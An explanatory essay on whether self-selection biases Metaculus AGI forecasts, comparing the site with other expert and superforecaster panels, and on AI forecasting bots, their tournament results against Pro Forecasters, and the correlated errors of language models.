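Another reply is that people who always expect fast progress should learn from scoring to be more careful, because they lose points if they keep predicting that AI systems will reach some benchmark score within months and the systems don't. This takes practice, and in a discussion of *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, one Metaculus user thought his forecasts had become okay only after about 100 of his questions had resolved.

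People who chose to forecast AI have sometimes been too optimistic about benchmarks and sometimes too cautious. In the survey about 2025, which anyone could join, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 88%, and the best result was 81%. Epoch AI also found that respondents had been too cautious about Cybench, a test of hacking skills. If an interest in AI biased these people, it didn't push every forecast in the same direction. But no one's forecast of when AGI will arrive can be scored directly until those questions resolve.

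Defenders also cite 2025, when the median date for general AI moved from April 2030 to June 2033. That change shows the forecasters aren't enthusiasts who only ever move their dates earlier, but they could still always be several years too early, even if they react sensibly to disappointing news.

New members could have caused some of the move. Metaculus reported early in 2025 that the Astral Codex Ten contest had twice as many forecasters as the year before, and the Bridgewater contest more than ten times as many. If some of the newcomers went on to forecast AGI and predicted later dates than the regulars, that would support the selection argument, because it would mean the regulars had predicted earlier dates than a broader crowd would have. Nobody has published how many of the newcomers forecast on the AGI questions, so this is only a possibility.

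### How other panels answered

Another way to look for bias is to compare Metaculus with groups that chose their members differently. The table gives each group's median alongside the General AI median from about the same time.

| Panel | Its median | General AI median | Gap | Could wording explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, October 2022 | 2060 | 2040 | 20 years | Almost none of it |
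| Experts in the persuasion tournament, October 2022 | 2046 | 2040 | 6 years | Almost none of it |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | 2032 | 10 years | Possibly all |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | 2050 | 2032 | 18 years | Possibly all |
| Superforecasters on the same panel, spring 2026 | 2047 | 2032 | 15 years | Possibly all |

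The persuasion tournament is the best comparison because its definition was so similar to the one in the General AI question. Participants gave a date for a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The General AI question has a model car task instead of the video game.

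Dropping the robot and adding the video game should have made the tournament's date earlier, if it made any difference. Metaculus users gave even odds that a system would pass all four weak AGI tests by 2028, and one of those tests is the same game. They must have thought the game would very probably be beaten long before 2040, so adding it wouldn't have delayed their General AI date by much, while dropping the robot could have brought it forward. If the tournament's superforecasters had agreed with Metaculus about AI, their median should have been between 2028 and 2040, but it was 2060.

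This is good evidence that the two groups disagreed about AI and not only about the meaning of AGI. The superforecasters also knew what Metaculus users thought. One team wrote in its notes that the weak AGI date had moved six years closer that year, and argued that it might be wise to defer somewhat to the Metaculus community because of its accuracy record.

The experts' six-year gap is less informative. Only 23 or 24 of the tournament's 89 experts answered, and a typical 90% interval ran from 2029 to 2097, so a few different respondents could have closed the gap. Only 32 to 34 of the 80 superforecasters answered, so even a carefully recruited panel has some self-selection.

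AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on their publications, so the surveys are a natural way to check whether Metaculus users represent AI researchers. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2042. That standard covers plumbing and surgery as well as office work, and it is far harder to meet than the tests in the Metaculus question, which include assembling a model car.

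Small changes in wording have had large effects on this survey's results. In 2023, the researchers' median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2047, while their median for when all occupations could be fully automated was 2116, although an occupation is presumably just a collection of tasks. Since questions about nearly the same thing produced medians 69 years apart among the same kind of people, a ten-year gap between forecasts that use two very different definitions isn't evidence of a disagreement.

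The researchers' answers also changed a lot without any change in how people joined. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* says the predicted date for machines that could do every task shifted by only about a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The Metaculus dates moved earlier at about the same time, so at least part of their shift was probably a response to news that also influenced people outside the site.

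The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses another demanding definition of AGI. In its 2026 update, AGI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is easier than Metaculus's test in one respect, because no robot has to build anything. But LEAP's definition is clearly stricter overall, because a system could pass the General AI question's exams and still be worse than a good lawyer, accountant or film editor at their actual jobs.

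LEAP's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed, so their median of 2050 means they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, their median would be later. Metaculus forecasters can put probability on never, or on dates after 2100, so the real gap between the two groups is larger than 18 years.

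The persuasion tournament suggests that the stricter definition could still account for the whole difference. Its superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. In the survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as much as that would. More people answered the later survey, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the stricter wording moved the date by decades. LEAP's definition is somewhere between the two in strictness.

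Superforecasters have also moved towards earlier dates. Their 2022 figure of 2060 had no cut-off at 2100, and the median would have been about 2055 if you counted only the part of their forecast before 2100. By 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP gave 2047, eight years earlier than 2055, for something much harder than the four tests. The two panels may have different members, but the change suggests that the 20-year disagreement of 2022 would be much smaller today if both groups answered the same question.

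### What data would settle it

Metaculus could start by calculating a separate community prediction for each kind of user. It already has data on when people joined, which contests they entered, how often they update and whether they forecast on anything besides AI. A short voluntary questionnaire could add their profession, how they found the site and whether they work on AI. If the medians for contest entrants, AI specialists and people who mostly forecast elections were all within a few months of one another, the mix of users would hardly affect the community prediction, and that version of the selection argument would fail.

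If the groups' forecasts differed by years, Metaculus could weight each group by its share of the population of interest. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* takes this approach, presenting both raw and reweighted answers because the people who replied were not typical users. About 79% of them were highly engaged with effective altruism, compared with 49% in a broader survey of the movement.

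Reweighting the forecasts requires choosing whether they should represent the public, AI researchers or people with well-informed judgement. Statistics agencies know the make-up of the public, and it is possible to count AI researchers by their publications, but nobody has comparable data on people with well-informed judgement. Metaculus could weight each group of forecasters by its record on AI questions, but this would use a small number of short-term questions to decide who is right about AGI.

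Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the people in a group who join and those who don't. An economist who forecasts AGI for fun may expect it much sooner than most economists. To check for this among its own members, Metaculus could pick 200 registered users at random, pay them to answer the General AI question without seeing the community prediction, and compare their dates with the volunteers' dates. If nearly all of them replied, the average chance they gave to AGI by a particular year would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect an imbalance as large as the invented one above.

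Comparing Metaculus users with people who have never joined would require a different test. A participant in *Delegate a forecast*, a forum thread, listed ten groups who could answer one AGI question, including AI experts, economists, historians, superforecasters and the top 100 Metaculus users. Someone who replied with forecasts for two of the groups expected historians to differ most from AI researchers. It would be easier for the Forecasting Research Institute to put the exact text of the General AI question to its existing panel. Any remaining gap between the panel and Metaculus would then reflect a disagreement about AI, and comparing the panel's answer with its own forecasts of 2047 and 2050 would show how many years the change in definition adds or removes.

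## AI systems as forecasters on the site

Programmers can create Metaculus accounts for bots that make forecasts, and since 2024 the site has run bot tournaments with prize money. In September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which bots and people compete together.

### How a bot makes a forecast

The simplest bots are Metaculus's own, which it uses to compare language models. According to Metaculus, each one starts with a question's title, background and resolution criteria. It queries a search service, usually AskNews, and gets back a summary of recent news. It then puts all of this into a prompt of about 30 lines for a language model such as GPT-5.1.

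The bot prompts the model to act as a professional forecaster at a job interview. For a yes/no question, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes, and then give a probability. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Since the model's answer can vary between runs, the bot runs the prompt five times, combines the results and submits a single forecast through the site's API.

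People who enter the tournaments usually add more steps. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, uses several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, according to its maker. Many bots also limit how extreme their forecasts can be. On a logarithmic score multiplied by 100, a bot that forecasts 97% instead of 99% scores about 2 points lower if it is right and about 110 points higher if it is wrong.

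That protection is useful because bots can fail in odd ways. Metaculus (2026) describes bots that treated an open question as already resolved and submitted a forecast close to certainty. Another bot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error.

### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus tests bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In spring 2026 it opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. Ten Pro Forecasters also answered about a third of the questions, in private so that bots couldn't copy them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another.

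Metaculus then pooled the Pros' forecasts and compared them with the pooled forecasts of ten bots. It chose the bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. If it had chosen them by their results on the shared questions, some would have been picked because of luck, and the group would have looked better than it was.

The result is a peer score that compares only the forecasts the two teams have in place when a question closes. If the Pros gave what happened a 60% chance and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

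| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside it is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 given there.

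The drop in the bots' scores between late 2024 and mid-2025 may reflect a change in the questions. The 2024 rounds had only yes/no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a bigger lead. On yes/no questions alone, the bots' score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026, a large improvement, though smaller than the one in their overall scores.

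The last two rounds don't prove that the teams are equally good. A real gap of five points in either direction could easily have produced the summer result. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which brought the averages close together.

Individual Pros are still ahead of most individual bots, but by less than before. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Pooling more bots made the result worse. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.1, far below the best ten. The opposite seems to be true of the human crowd on Metaculus, where small groups of the best forecasters usually did worse than the whole crowd.

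On numeric questions, bots had one advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. When the answer had to be a whole number, some makers had their bots put all the probability in thin spikes on the whole numbers, which is hard for a person to do by hand. Metaculus converted these questions to a format that removes the advantage.

### Whether the FutureEval projection came true

In February 2026 Metaculus launched FutureEval, which combines the bot tournaments with a leaderboard of language models. The leaderboard covers the major models, which all use the same simple prompt to forecast most of the site's open questions. Each model gets a skill score, with GPT-4o set at zero. Metaculus also plots the scores against the models' release dates and fits a line through those that set a new record. At the launch, Metaculus projected that AI could surpass the Metaculus community by April 2026 and the Pro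 Forecasters by mid-2027.

The projected April date was too early. In May, Metaculus reported that the best models were close to the community prediction but hadn't passed it, and were about 16 points behind the Pros. If the models passed the community soon afterwards, the error was reasonable for a straight line fitted to noisy scores.

It is not yet known whether models will pass the Pros around June 2027, as Metaculus projected in May. Metaculus also estimated that models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a 16-point gap would take about 18 months to close, which from May would be November 2027. Metaculus plots models by release date, so it may have counted from a few months earlier.

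This projection is about a single model with a simple prompt, whereas the bot team that nearly tied with the Pros in 2026 pools ten programs designed for forecasting. The near-tie therefore doesn't mean that the projection came true early. Metaculus estimated that good custom software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Such software has come to matter more. One of Metaculus's own simple bots won the bot tournament in early 2025, but the best of them came 18th in spring 2026.

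### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus's simple bots also enter the Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026 one of them came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Much of its high rank must have come from answering nearly every question.

Custom bots did better. A bot from a start-up called Preseen came third in the same cup, behind two people. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. Bots took first, second and fifth places when it ended on 5 September. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang of Texas had developed the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

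This is good evidence that bots can now compete with strong human forecasters on this kind of question, but it is only one season, and luck has a large effect over about fifty questions. In the interim standings that Astral Codex Ten described in July, only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also lasts only four months, so it can't test forecasts about events years away.

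Cup scores also cover a question's whole lifetime, so bots benefit from being able to update at any hour. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and news on day 40 justifies raising the forecast from 50% to 95%. If the answer is yes, a bot that updates that day will finish about 6 points ahead of a person who makes the same change ten days later. That is a big advantage compared with the community prediction's average peer score of 14.8. The comparisons with the Pros are better evidence of judgement because they score only the forecasts in place at the end.

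Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, urged caution in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), while the summer cup was still going on and bots held five of the top ten places. He described such results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". His work gives him a reason to talk up AI forecasters, which makes his warning more persuasive.

De Neufville thinks bots are now close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier. He attributes this mainly to the amount of work they can do, and estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's bot worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He says bots' weaknesses include being unable to read some web pages and being too confident in their own reasoning.

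### Bots, the community prediction and Autocast

Metaculus leaves bots' forecasts out of the community prediction by default, so a bot can win a cup without affecting it. The community's predicted date on the General AI question therefore still comes from people's accounts. But the rule only covers who submits a forecast, so someone who asks a chatbot for a probability and enters the answer as their own still counts as a human forecaster.

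Metaculus now also offers its own AI forecasts through Autocast, a tool that answers almost any forecasting question a user asks. The political commentator Richard Hanania tried it in a livestream with Sylvain Chevalier, Metaculus's director of product. They asked about the chance of a war between the United States and China and the chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The bots' record in four-month tournaments gives little reason to trust an answer to the second question.

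Bots can also enter and win prizes in the 2027 contest with Astral Codex Ten, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus will post its own AI forecast on every question. If entrants can see that forecast before they enter their own, it could anchor them in the same way as the community prediction. Statements that "Metaculus" gives something a 30% chance will also be less clear, because the number could come from the crowd or from an AI.

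### When forecasters consult the same models

Many people already use AI to help them forecast. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, treats his firm's system like another professional. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

The pooled forecast may improve less, because a crowd cancels out mistakes only if people make different ones. Suppose everyone enters the midpoint between their own estimate and the same model's. If the model's estimate is 10 points too high, it makes the community prediction 5 points too high, however many people take part.

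Using models from different companies would help if the models made different mistakes. Spiro tested this by giving GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and backgrounds of 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models tended to overestimate the probability of yes. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 means three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models like them could never raise this above 1.3.

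However, some of this correlation would exist even if the models shared no mistakes, because all sensible forecasters are far off in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, and the three models averaged about 0.175. If the crowd's score reflects how unpredictable the events were, and the rest of the models' errors were independent, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The actual correlation of 0.77 is well above that, so the models probably do share mistakes, but fewer than that figure suggests.

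Spiro also checked whether the models had influenced the crowd, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro compared the last community prediction before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the right answers. After adjusting for the movement towards the right answers, Spiro estimated that a model forecast 10 points above the crowd's raised the crowd's forecast by only 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

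The timing is a more serious problem, because for many of these questions the second reading came only about two months after ChatGPT's release. Spiro measured the pull of models from around 2025, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The study therefore can't show how much AI influences the crowd in 2026. Spiro suggests a more informative experiment, in which researchers would randomly give AI help to some forecasters and not to others.

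Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were biased. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro attributes the early similarity to models learning human biases from their training data. But the comparison used only five subjects, one of which had just six questions after ChatGPT, so the change could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that models from different companies can correct one another. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models read one another's forecasts and revise their own on 202 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same information, the exchange improved their pooled forecast by about 2 points on the scale that Metaculus uses to compare bots with Pros. Groups made up of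 three copies of the same model did not improve. The mixed group's improvement was small, and it was the only significant result in four tests.

The leading bots may be less varied than their names suggest. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten best-placed respondents outside the company all used OpenAI's GPT-5 models for at least part of their final forecast, and nine of them used the same version, GPT-5.4.

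Shared mistakes would be a particular problem for forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as the best human ones have. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which AI seems to have done in September. People who ask the same model when AGI will arrive could all get a date that is too late for the same reason. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, a few dozen such people could noticeably move the General AI date, and Metaculus would count each of them as a separate human forecaster.
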